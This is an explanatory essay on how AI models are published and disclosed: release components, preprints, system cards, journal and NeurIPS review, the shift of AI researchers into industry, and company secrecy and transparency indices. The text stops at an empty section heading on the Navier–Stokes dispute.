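# Publishing AI models in academic venues, and what disclosure can do for safety

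## What does publishing an AI model involve?

Publishing an AI model means giving people outside the organisation that built it part of the model or an account of it. A company may post a paper on how it trained a language model, sell access to the system, or put the trained model online for anyone to download. In most sciences the usual route to publication is peer review, in which independent experts, overseen by an editor or conference committee, assess a manuscript before a venue accepts it. Most large language models have reached the public without peer review. The best-documented exception is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose paper appeared in the journal *Nature* in 2025. Whether more models should go through peer review, and whether wider disclosure makes the technology safer or more dangerous, depends a good deal on what the developer would publish.

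### What a developer can release

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, the numbers that a training program adjusts as it processes a large body of data. A release can also include the program itself, the data, the test results and the documentation. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a full release into 17 such components. It distinguishes two properties that are often both called "open": completeness, meaning how many of the components the producer releases, and openness, meaning whether the licences let others use, change and share them. A developer can also open some components and keep others closed, and the scheme in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, accounts for this.

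A **paper** describes the method and reports experiments. Readers can check whether the experiments support the conclusions, and a skilled team can try to recreate the program from the description. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) recounts an attempt to do this for 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.4% of them. Someone with bad intentions can also use the description, but needs the same skill and equipment as anyone else.

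Sharing **code** removes much of the guesswork from reproducing a paper's results. In a small replication study that Coakley and colleagues rely on, investigators reached the original conclusions for 6 of 7 papers that shared both code and data, but for only 5 of 15 that shared data alone. The direction is plausible, though the samples are too small to be strong evidence. In another study, investigators could run the code from only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that supplied it. Training code for a very large model is of little immediate use to anyone, well-meaning or not, who lacks the data and computing power to run it.

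Publishing the **training data** lets outsiders check it for private information, copied works, and test questions. Test questions matter a great deal because a model trained on them will score too well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found none that adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and test questions. With both the data and the code, outsiders could in principle rebuild a model, but few have the hardware to rebuild the largest ones. Publishing a dataset can also do harm by itself if it contains personal records or dangerous technical material.

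Anyone who has a model's **weights** can run it on their own machines, study its internals and change its behaviour through further training, including by removing its refusals of harmful requests. The developer cannot recall the files or monitor how people use them. Weights reveal little about how the model was made, so White and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight" to "open-source" for a model released without its data and training code. Outsiders can use such a model fully but may be unable to reproduce it.

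With **paid access**, customers send requests to a model on the company's computers through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to the company's. They can test how the model behaves but cannot see its inner workings or rebuild it. A rival can still train a new model on its answers, although some producers forbid this in their terms. A customer can still ask for help with something harmful, but the company can filter requests, log them and close the account.

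**Evaluation results** are easy to publish but hard to check. Most are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), the leading laboratories report most of these scores themselves, and independent verification follows weeks to months after a model's release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project to annotate published test results, found that 202 of 213 results for OpenAI's model GPT-5 lacked at least one of two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the limit on the answers' length. Third parties had produced 87% of the 213 results, so they omit these settings as well as developers. Three organisations reported scores on one mathematics test, MATH-500, that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. A score gives an attacker very little information beyond a hint about which tasks a model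 does well.

### Four kinds of document

Written accounts of AI models come in four main forms. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly without peer review, often on the free server arXiv. A technical report is a developer's own account of a model, which it also publishes without outside review. A system card, which the developer issues at or near release, covers a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A peer-reviewed paper has passed review by independent experts at a journal or conference. These forms overlap. Companies post technical reports on arXiv, and many conference papers have already circulated for months as preprints.

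| Document | Who checks it before it appears | When outside criticism arrives | Who can insist on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | The authors; the server does little gatekeeping | After posting | Nobody outside the author team |
| Technical report | The developer's staff | After release | Nobody outside the developer |
| System card | The developer's staff, sometimes with invited outside testers | Partly before release, mostly after | The developer decides what goes in |
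| Peer-reviewed paper | Independent experts whom an editor or committee chooses | Before acceptance | The editor or committee, by refusing to publish |

System cards are the hardest to classify, because they sometimes include outside work. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for instance, reports attacks on the model by several external organisations that OpenAI had asked to look for weaknesses. But developers follow no common template. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared documents from five leading developers and found major differences in their scope and depth. Across 100 model cards, which are similar to system cards but shorter, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones often appeared less than half the time. Readers who notice such a gap in a system card can only complain, because they don't have a journal referee's opportunity to ask for changes before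 publication.

An editor can keep a paper out of a journal but cannot take down the preprint, withdraw the model's weights or delay the product. If a company launches a model on the day it submits the paper, the public will have the model before the company receives the reviews.

### Review at a journal

*Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* (Skipper, 2021) describes the process at *Nature* and its sister journals from the position of *Nature*'s editor-in-chief. An in-house editor with research experience in the subject first reads each submission, asks whether the work is new and whether the evidence supports the claims, and turns many papers away. The editor sends the rest to two or three referees who can together judge all of the methods, or to more if a paper spans several disciplines. The authors revise and the referees look again, which may raise new questions, so papers typically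 go through several rounds. At each stage, the editor weighs the referees' advice and the authors' replies and makes the decision.

BMC's *Editorial process after submission* lists the possible decisions at another group of journals: acceptance without changes, minor revision, major revision, or rejection. The journal has the most leverage when it asks for a major revision, because the editor can hold the paper back until the authors have run a missing experiment or dropped a claim they cannot support.

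For a long time, readers saw only the outcome of peer review. In 2020, *Nature* began giving authors the option of publishing the referees' reports. It now publishes the reports and the authors' replies for every accepted research paper submitted since 16 June 2025, as its publisher, Springer Nature, announced in *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025). Readers can therefore see which claims the referees challenged and what the authors changed. Referees stay anonymous unless they choose otherwise.

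### Review at a machine-learning conference

A conference has to finish by a fixed date, so it fits everything into one cycle. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's leading venues, asks authors for an anonymous PDF with at most nine pages of main text, any appendices, and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and social impact (NeurIPS, 2026, main-track handbook). Referees bid for the papers they feel able to judge, and authors and referees are not supposed to know each other's identities.

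The NeurIPS main track followed the same 2026 timetable as the evaluations and datasets track, whose dates NeurIPS (2026) published. Referees had from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews. They rated quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and gave an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An area chair, the researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then wrote a first verdict for the authors, listing the concerns that would decide the outcome. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that this list amounts to a promise, because authors may ignore any concern it omits.

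Authors received the reviews on 22 July and had five days to answer, in text of up to 10,000 characters per review. They could report new results but could not submit a revised paper. The referees and area chair then discussed the paper with the authors for a week, and among themselves for another week. Decisions were due on 24 September, just under four months after reviewing began. NeurIPS expects authors to improve accepted papers in response to the reviews, but its schedule has no second round in which referees check that they did. If a paper has a serious flaw that a written reply cannot fix, the area chair advises the authors to revise it and submit it elsewhere. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors choose whether to publish the reviews of rejected ones.

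### What referees see

Referees at both kinds of venue judge a manuscript and may also receive code. The NeurIPS main track encourages authors to upload code and data in a ZIP file of up to 100 MB, which is far too small for the weights of a large language model. Referees do not have to open the file, and those who run the code do so at their own risk. The organisers do not vet it and recommend using an isolated machine. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, referees of theoretical papers should check the core arguments closely enough to be confident in them, but need not verify every line. The review form allows a referee to be "fairly confident" in a score while declaring that they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details.

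Retraining a large model is even less feasible. A NeurIPS referee has four weeks and other papers to read, and usually has neither the developer's data nor its hardware. Some venues add checks to normal refereeing. The NeurIPS evaluations track requires working code at submission if a paper's main contribution is a reusable tool, and volunteers at the IEEE Supercomputing conference try to repeat results and award badges to the papers that pass (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025, *The present and future of peer review*). Normally, a referee establishes whether the evidence in the manuscript would support the claims if the authors had reported it completely and honestly. Even a careful referee can miss a contaminated training set or a bug in the scoring program, and overworked and inconsistent referees cause further problems.

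### Why AI favours preprints and conferences

Speed is a large part of the reason AI researchers use conferences and preprints. Aczel and colleagues estimate that papers typically wait several months for a review, and years if they are repeatedly rejected and revised. Such waits are a problem in a field growing as fast as AI. Coakley and colleagues counted 1,206 papers at the five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Conferences give decisions by a known date, and researchers can post preprints without waiting for one. Physicists had already shown that a field could work from preprints. Formal peer review is also newer than its reputation suggests. The Royal Society consulted referees as early as 1832, but most of science had no formal system until the 1970s.

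Conferences have since adapted their rules to preprints. NeurIPS accepts work that is already on arXiv, partly so that authors can publicly date their results, and it treats preprints and published papers alike when deciding what counts as earlier work. Allowing preprints weakens anonymity. Posting a paper before review affects its chances of acceptance, and Aczel and colleagues report that authors at top institutions seem to benefit most.

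Coakley and colleagues used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from the five conferences and found that the proportion of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The rise began before NeurIPS introduced the first reproducibility checklist in 2019, and the researchers found no statistical evidence that checklists sped it up. Authors seem to have changed their practice largely without referees forcing them to.

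Studies that compare preprints with the final published versions usually find only minor changes, as Aczel and colleagues point out, which suggests that a field may not lose much by reading papers before review. But those studies can only cover papers that later passed review somewhere, and many of those papers were presumably written with referees in mind. The finding therefore does not carry over to a technical report that a company never submits for review, because the company has no referees to satisfy.

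### Validation, diffusion and harm

People who argue about publication often have different purposes in mind. One is validation, or finding out whether a claim is true. Peer review mainly serves this purpose. In Springer Nature's 2025 announcement, Skipper says it is meant to improve the paper and help authors tighten their claims. Another purpose is diffusion, or getting knowledge to people who can use it. A preprint does this better than a journal because it is immediate and free. The third is preventing harm, which sometimes calls for telling everyone, as when a model leaks private data and users need to know, and sometimes for telling almost no one, as when a working attack has no known defence.

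Publishing a model can serve one of these purposes and damage another. Posting weights spreads a capability widely without validating the developer's claims about how it trained the model. An outside laboratory that tests a model in confidence can establish that a claim is true without the public learning anything. The NeurIPS code of ethics includes, in one list of measures for authors, both providing enough information to reproduce their results and controlling access to models with a high risk of misuse. An author whose model is dangerous may be unable to do both. Referees can send such a paper to a separate panel of ethics reviewers, who can comment on it but cannot reject it. Only the programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, and NeurIPS reserves that for extreme cases.

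## Why has AI research moved into companies?

Companies build nearly all of the leading AI models, so they make most of the decisions about what to disclose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry and one to academia. The previous edition put industry's share for 2024 at about 90%. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the list, chooses the models by hand for reasons such as record results or frequent citation, so the figures cover prominent models rather than all models trained.

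The building of large models has moved into companies, along with a growing share of the researchers, but universities still write most of the papers. Among 2024 AI publications with known author affiliations, academia accounted for 68.1% and industry for 11.5%.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census Bureau employment data to follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. It defines an AI researcher as anyone whose papers fall most often in AI or a neighbouring field, and industry as any employer outside higher education. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Between the early 2000s and 2020–21, the number of AI researchers in American universities roughly tripled, from 3,800 to 12,000, while the number in industry grew more than sixfold, from 3,500 to 22,500.

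By the same counts, industry's share of publishing scientists across all fields rose from about 43% to 58% over the period, compared with 48% to 65% for AI. Causes specific to AI are therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift.

### Pay

Pay is the best-measured cause. According to Akcigit and colleagues, an AI researcher at the threshold of the top 1% in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. The equivalent academic's pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to roughly $1.5 million, whereas the same gap for scientists in all fields grew by 75%. These figures leave out unexercised stock options, so they probably understate what companies pay. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation, but part of that fall may reflect a growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers in the sample.

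Top pay in industry began to rise sharply in the early 2010s, around the time that AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year also rose, from about 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by 2021. Most of those who left were young. The rate reached 6.6% for researchers under 40, compared with 1.1% for older researchers. Three years after the move, researchers who had left for industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who had changed universities. In the sciences as a whole, that premium was 23%.

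This evidence is consistent with money drawing people out of universities, but does not prove that it does. The advances that raised salaries also made company work more interesting and better equipped, and nobody has varied pay while holding those other factors constant. The earnings of the top 1% also have little bearing on a typical researcher who leaves in their early thirties, for whom the 63% premium is more relevant.

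Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cite evidence that researchers accept about 20% less pay for industrial jobs that allow publication than for comparable jobs that forbid it. This gives companies a reason to let their staff publish. In the interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), every interviewee in industry still cared about publishing in academic venues. Apple published little at the time, and other researchers often took this as a sign that its research had not got very far.

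### Computing power and data

Training a leading model takes more hardware than a university can buy. Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging and curating knowledge. The cost of hardware explains very well why academia produced only one notable model in 2025, but it is harder to establish whether it also explains why individual researchers leave academia.

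The best evidence is where academics go when they leave. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It improves predictably with more data and computing power. Akcigit and colleagues found that afterwards, the yearly rate at which academics under 40 left for large, old firms (at least 1,000 employees and 20 years old) rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other firms stayed at 2.6%. The large, old firms were also the best placed to train big models.

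But many of these firms also pay extremely well, so we can't tell from the pattern whether researchers were drawn by the hardware or the money. The pattern may also be partly due to how "old firm" is defined. Google was founded in 1998 and turned 20 in 2018, which could have moved its recruits into that category just as the rise began. OpenAI and Anthropic have enormous computing power but are too young to be included.

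There is even less evidence that access to data drew researchers to companies. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled images released to all researchers in 2009, so a university group could then do leading work with public data. Large firms now hold vast private datasets, which some researchers presumably want to use. Neither Akcigit and colleagues nor Chesterman and Loy measure how many people moved for that reason.

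### Unreleased models and freedom from grants

A company's staff can study a model's inner workings, and can start months before its release. For someone who wants to know what the most capable systems can do, this access may matter more than salary. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who joined OpenAI in June 2026, wrote that nobody can witness the forefront of AI without "going in". The evidence for this motive is mainly statements like his. They deserve to be taken seriously, but people who have just accepted a well-paid job may not give a reliable account of why they took it.

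Universities also expect researchers to raise their own funds. Chesterman and Loy count grant applications among the most time-consuming and least rewarding academic duties. Company researchers mostly avoid this work, although managers can cancel a project as easily as a funding agency can refuse one. No study discussed here links grant-writing to researchers leaving universities. Because scientists in every field write grant applications, the burden might help explain the shift to companies across all the sciences, but it is a poor explanation for anything particular to AI.

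### Conference papers as a hiring signal

Publishing in academic venues helps companies recruit. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched authors from 89 computer science conferences to online professional profiles and followed the careers of about 150,000 people worldwide. Three years after finishing their doctorates, 61% of the 2005 graduates were in academia, compared with 47% of the 2020 graduates. The share at six large companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5% to 11%, and the share on the tenure track, the route to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an earlier figure of 70% for new PhD graduates who go straight into industry. That figure is presumably higher because it covers only AI specialists.

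For each additional AI paper that a student published before finishing a doctorate, the chance of starting at one of the six companies was 0.7 percentage points higher, a 9% increase over the average. Papers in other areas of computer science were instead associated with taking an academic job. These are only correlations, since students who want to work at Google may write AI papers for that reason.

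To get better evidence of cause and effect, Miserocchi and colleagues studied submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes both accepted and rejected papers with their reviews. Referees score each paper from 1 to 10. Papers averaging above 6.5 are usually accepted and those below 5 are usually rejected, but in between, the decision depends heavily on which editor handles the paper. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a second review would have rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted. Researchers of similar merit can therefore receive different decisions.

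The researchers took about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and set aside those who already worked at one of the six companies. They then estimated each author's chance of acceptance, *p*, from the referees' scores and the author's age, education, publications and previous jobs. Each rejected author received a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone with a 75% chance of acceptance therefore counted nine times as much as someone with a 25% chance, and the rejected group as a whole came to resemble the accepted one. Finally, they compared how employment changed in the two groups:

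effect of acceptance = change among accepted authors − change among reweighted rejected authors

Having a paper accepted raised the probability of moving to one of the six companies by 2.9 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two. Miserocchi and colleagues summarise their estimates as a rise of 2 to 6 points. Few people make this move, so the effect is proportionally large. Even the estimate without reweighting, 2.4 points, puts the rate for accepted authors 54% above that for rejected authors. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, at 9.4 points by the third year, compared with about 2 points for academics already in post.

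Among students and postdocs, acceptance made men more likely to move to the six companies but had no measurable effect on their chances of a tenure-track job. For women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track job by about 7 percentage points within two years and had no lasting effect on moves to the companies. The sample contained only 728 women, so the size of the tenure-track effect is uncertain.

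Some of the recruitment happens at the conference. Companies pay $5,000 to $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a booth and a chance to meet authors. Students and postdocs whose papers were accepted were about 1 percentage point more likely to join one of the smaller sponsors within a year. They were no more likely to join companies that had sponsored the conference only in the year before or after, so meeting people there probably helped companies recruit them.

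The comparison depends on the two groups being alike in everything the researchers could not observe. Even after the weighting, they differed in something the researchers could observe, as accepted papers had average scores 0.38 points higher. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its list of top firms leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, several ways of matching the authors gave similar results. Accepted authors were also no more likely than rejected ones to report having a job, so it is unlikely that they had simply updated their profiles more often.

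Publication therefore contributes to the move of AI researchers into companies, because companies use referees' and editors' decisions to choose whom to hire. A university laboratory that publishes successfully in AI makes its students easier to recruit. However, the ICLR comparison shows only who gets recruited, not how many people would have left academia without the conference. If a company has a fixed number of vacancies, an accepted author may take a job that would otherwise have gone to a rejected one. Without conferences, companies would probably look harder at preprints, code and professors' recommendations.

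*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) also found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to companies. Schneier and Sanders report from that work that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This ratio comes from a statistical model and compares two groups that differ in both career length and citations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of being highly cited.

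### What researchers produce after they leave

Both large studies found that researchers publish much less after they join a company. Each study compared these researchers with others who changed jobs within academia, because people who never change jobs may differ in ambition or circumstances.

| | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved | US academics who left for industry | Computer scientists who joined one of six companies |
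| Comparison group | Academics who moved within academia | Researchers who took tenure-track jobs |
| Time after the move | Three years | Five years |
| Change in papers per year | Down about 65% | Down about 57% (AI papers 46%, others 65%) |
| Change in patents per year | Up about 530% | Not measured |

The proportional rise in patents is large because it starts from almost nothing. Before the move, the researchers who left averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. Given those averages, the estimates amount to roughly 1.4 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents per person per year. The patent estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about a doubling to an eighteenfold increase. A patent discloses an invention but gives the owner exclusive rights over it.

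Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year, and 1,978 in other areas of computer science, because researchers choose the six companies over academic posts. The missing AI papers would equal about 9% of what the five leading AI conferences published in 2024. The team treats the estimate with caution because researchers bound for the companies had been publishing at an increasing rate beforehand, perhaps to attract an offer. The estimate is too high if they would have slowed down anyway, and too low if they would have kept accelerating.

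Akcigit and colleagues found no such divergence before the move, which makes their comparison somewhat cleaner. But researchers who have lost interest in writing papers may be more willing to leave, and neither study can rule that out. The studies also can't distinguish researchers who chose to stop publishing from those whose employers wouldn't let them, and companies have become more reluctant to publish.

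### Economists and philosophers follow

In 2026 the recruitment spread to people who study AI's effects on society. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind, and the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin also went to Google DeepMind. The journalist Celia Ford described these moves that June in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, published in the newsletter Transformer. She noted that median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

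The argument for joining a company is that it gives scholars more knowledge and influence. Companies make important decisions about AI out of public view. An economist on staff can see the evidence early and argue before a decision is final, while an outside critic often has to work from a press release. If the technology is as consequential as these scholars expect, improving one company's choices slightly could matter more than publishing many journal articles.

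Ford, however, compares these moves to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they regulate. An employee will find some topics off limits, and may drift towards colleagues' opinions without noticing. Academics who hope for such a job may also soften what they write. The companies gain credibility from the appointments whether or not they take their new employees' advice. In practical terms, an economist employed by Anthropic can also no longer serve as an independent referee of its work.

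Ford concedes that academics have bad incentives of their own and that employees of AI companies are, for now, surprisingly willing to criticise their employers in public. The worry about independence is reasonable, but it is still a prediction, because her evidence is a handful of prominent researchers and it is too early to compare what they published before and after they moved to companies.

### Is it a brain drain?

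Complaints that companies hire away academic researchers predate ChatGPT. Uber hired much of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory in 2015, and in Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) the computer scientist Ed Lazowska called such recruitment a tragedy of the commons. Each company benefits from hiring a professor, but together they leave fewer people to train the next generation, which eventually hurts industry too.

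A common reply is that company research is not lost to science, since other researchers cite it heavily. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that industry researchers received on average twice as many citations as academics while publishing less. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) also found that corporate papers had more impact over the preceding decade, but left open how much of the difference came from companies hiring already successful researchers.

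Studies that follow the same researchers before and after they join industry are a better test, but their findings conflict. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that the novelty and impact of researchers' work tended to decline after the move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies became relatively more likely to write papers in the most-cited tenth in AI, and less likely to in the rest of computer science. In more recent figures, Stanford HAI counted 19 industry-only papers among the 100 most cited of 2022 but only six among those of 2024, although the newer papers are still accumulating citations. Citation counts also cover only the work that companies choose to publish.

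Researchers can also work in both academia and industry. The proportion of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, while it barely changed among scientists generally. The true figures are probably higher, because the records that Akcigit and colleagues used miss most consulting work. A professor with a company post can keep teaching and may gain access to better equipment, but the company also gains influence over someone the public may regard as an independent expert. Among academics who did leave for industry, roughly 30% stayed there less than five years.

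The direction of movement may have changed recently. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report, says that the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates took jobs in academia rather than industry. This second-hand account omits the underlying numbers, so it can't outweigh two decades of employment records. But Akcigit and colleagues' data end in 2021, and the ICLR comparison covers people who first submitted by 2020, so neither study could have detected such a change.

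If AI research has moved into companies because they have the hardware, the most direct remedy is public computing programmes. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that publicly provided computing power and data may matter as much as traditional research subsidies. Schneier and Sanders point to Apertus, a language model from Switzerland. Two federal universities built it with the national supercomputing centre and released the data and development process along with the weights. Apertus is evidence that public institutions can produce a fully open model, but its makers did not intend it to compete with the most capable commercial systems.

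Whether such programmes would keep researchers in universities depends on how much hardware matters to them compared with salary. A government could use the ICLR method to find out, by comparing departures from university groups that narrowly won a large allocation of computing time with departures from groups that narrowly missed one.

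## What do AI companies publish, and what do they hold back?

More than half of the 317 AI start-ups worth over $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025 have never led a scientific paper, according to a July 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of science, and his colleagues. Large established companies such as Google publish far more, but they also seem to have become more selective. In general, companies publish results that attract customers and recruits, and hold back details that a rival could copy.

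### Start-ups and scientific papers

Ioannidis's team searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from each start-up. They counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first or last author, which usually means the person who did most of the work or the person who supervised it. This left 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. Together the start-ups produced about one in a thousand AI papers in 2025, according to Celina Zhao's report for *Science*, which Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reproduces.

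The top 5% of firms, about 16 companies, received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. The next most cited were Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for others to download. Even at OpenAI, which employs roughly 4,500 people, only eight researchers had written five or more papers that met the counting rule.

In 2015 Ioannidis was the first to point out publicly that Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, had no peer-reviewed studies supporting its product, which turned out to be fraudulent. He now asks how anyone can judge whether AI companies' claims are real and reproducible without scientific documents. The comparison is imperfect because customers can test a chatbot much more easily than patients could test a blood analyser, but they cannot check what the company says about its training data.

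The count also leaves out a lot of research. It excludes papers that a company's engineers wrote with a university group if the first author is a student and the last is a professor. It also excludes blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies now use to announce research. The exclusion of Google and other large firms, which are not start-ups, has the biggest effect on the totals. By Stanford HAI's count, industry's share of AI publications is more than a hundred times that of the start-ups, although the two counts follow different rules.

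Many of the firms without papers may have had no research to publish, because a company can become very valuable by selling software that runs on another firm's model. The preprint is therefore good evidence that investors do not insist on scientific papers, but weak evidence that these companies are hiding discoveries.

Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, thinks the debate should be about whether companies release enough code, data or weights for others to verify their work and build on it, not whether they publish in journals or on blogs. By that standard, a blog post with downloadable weights can be more useful than a journal article without them.

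### Company papers at conferences

Two studies of conference papers do cover the large companies, and both found that industry's share has fallen from a peak around 2020. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences for company funding. The share with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. Coakley and colleagues counted papers with at least one author from a company. At the five conferences they studied, that share peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen noticeably by 2024.

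The conferences have grown so much that industry's share could fall while its output rose, so neither result means that companies write fewer papers. Gnewuch and Ruas also miss company papers that do not acknowledge the employer's funding, and they left out NeurIPS because their database did not cover it.

Companies may be moving to their own channels because they no longer need conferences to get noticed. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. But industry-funded papers also increasingly cite one another.

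The decline began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the commercial race that followed the release cannot have started it, though it may have prolonged it.

The papers that companies still publish have become more thorough. Coakley and colleagues checked papers for seven items that help others reproduce the work, including code, data and a description of the hardware. For each item, conference and year, they compared how often academic and industry papers supplied the item. Academic papers did better from 2014 to 2017, and industry papers have done better since 2018. Over the whole period, industry papers did better in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177. Chance could explain that difference, but the totals combine two periods with opposite results, so they are a poor guide to recent practice.

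One explanation, from Coakley and colleagues, is that the remaining company papers are essentially academic work by people with academic habits, and that the code no longer gives the company an advantage. If so, better documentation is compatible with greater secrecy, because companies would be carefully documenting the work they can share without losing an advantage and submitting nothing about the rest.

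### Why companies hold research back

For about a decade, technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that after ChatGPT's release, leading companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. Publishing still helps companies recruit, but they now have more to lose by doing it.

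Patents give AI companies little protection. A drug company can publish a discovery because a patent stops competitors from selling the drug. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told *Science* that AI companies have learned they often gain little by disclosing technical advances. One likely reason is that a rival can use a patented training method inside its own data centre, where the patent holder cannot see it. Academics who move to industry file many more patents than before, so companies evidently find patents useful for something, but a patent does not make it safe to publish a valuable method.

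The transformer is the standard cautionary tale about publishing, because Google published the design and its competitors now build their language models on it. Google patented aspects of it, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubts that anyone is paying Google for it. A manager who wants to block a paper can point to this case. But it is unclear whether publishing hurt Google overall, because the company has also benefited from outsiders' improvements to the transformer, and nobody can know how far it would have got by keeping the design secret.

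Slow review also deters companies from publishing, because a model may be out of date before a journal finishes reviewing a paper about it. Abdalla adds that a company's job is to make money, not to advance science.

Companies can also redirect research without changing their rules on publication. In 2026 Google DeepMind broke up the team behind AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and led to a Nobel Prize. The *Financial Times* described this as a shift in strategy. One blogger, at Roughly Daily, interprets it as a move away from published research and towards discoveries that Google would keep proprietary. What the team's former members publish over the next few years will be better evidence of whether that is right.

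Some people worry more about the research itself than about secrecy. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI research risks speeding up the development of dangerous models whether or not companies publish it. Secrecy might slow a company's rivals, but the company can still use what it has learned.

### Why Chinese start-ups publish more

Ioannidis's team found that firms in China consistently published more papers than firms in the United States. The most likely explanation is that their business strategies differ. Leading Chinese companies have favoured open-weight models, while leading American laboratories have increasingly kept the details of their best models secret. In the summer of 2026, for example, Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up in the study, released the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models.

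A paper reveals less about a model that anyone can already download and study. It may also persuade developers elsewhere to build on the model, which helps a company trying to win users from better-known American rivals. The mix of firms could also matter. Megvii, for example, works on computer vision, which has its own large conferences. The preprint's totals cannot separate these explanations, and a high paper count does not mean that a company discloses its data or safety tests.

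### Disclosure about the models themselves

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their main models, wherever they disclose it. The first edition, in 2023, gave companies one point for each of 100 pieces of information they disclosed. These included what data the company had trained the model on, what it paid the workers who labelled data and moderated content, and when people should not use the model. The Atlantic's *We Don't Actually Know If AI Is Taking Over Everything* (2023) reported that the ten companies averaged 37 points and the best barely passed 50.

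The December 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, found that transparency had declined. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the result and said the industry was withholding key information. The overlap between training data and test questions is one example.

The index gives credit for disclosure whatever the content, so a company earns the same point for revealing generous wages or terrible ones. The average score can also change because the researchers include different companies. Still, the index covers information that conference papers leave out. Papers have become better documented while companies have become more secretive about their models, which is possible because most conference papers are not about a company's main product. Companies also withhold most of their data on how people use their models after release, which outsiders would need to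 study actual harm.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

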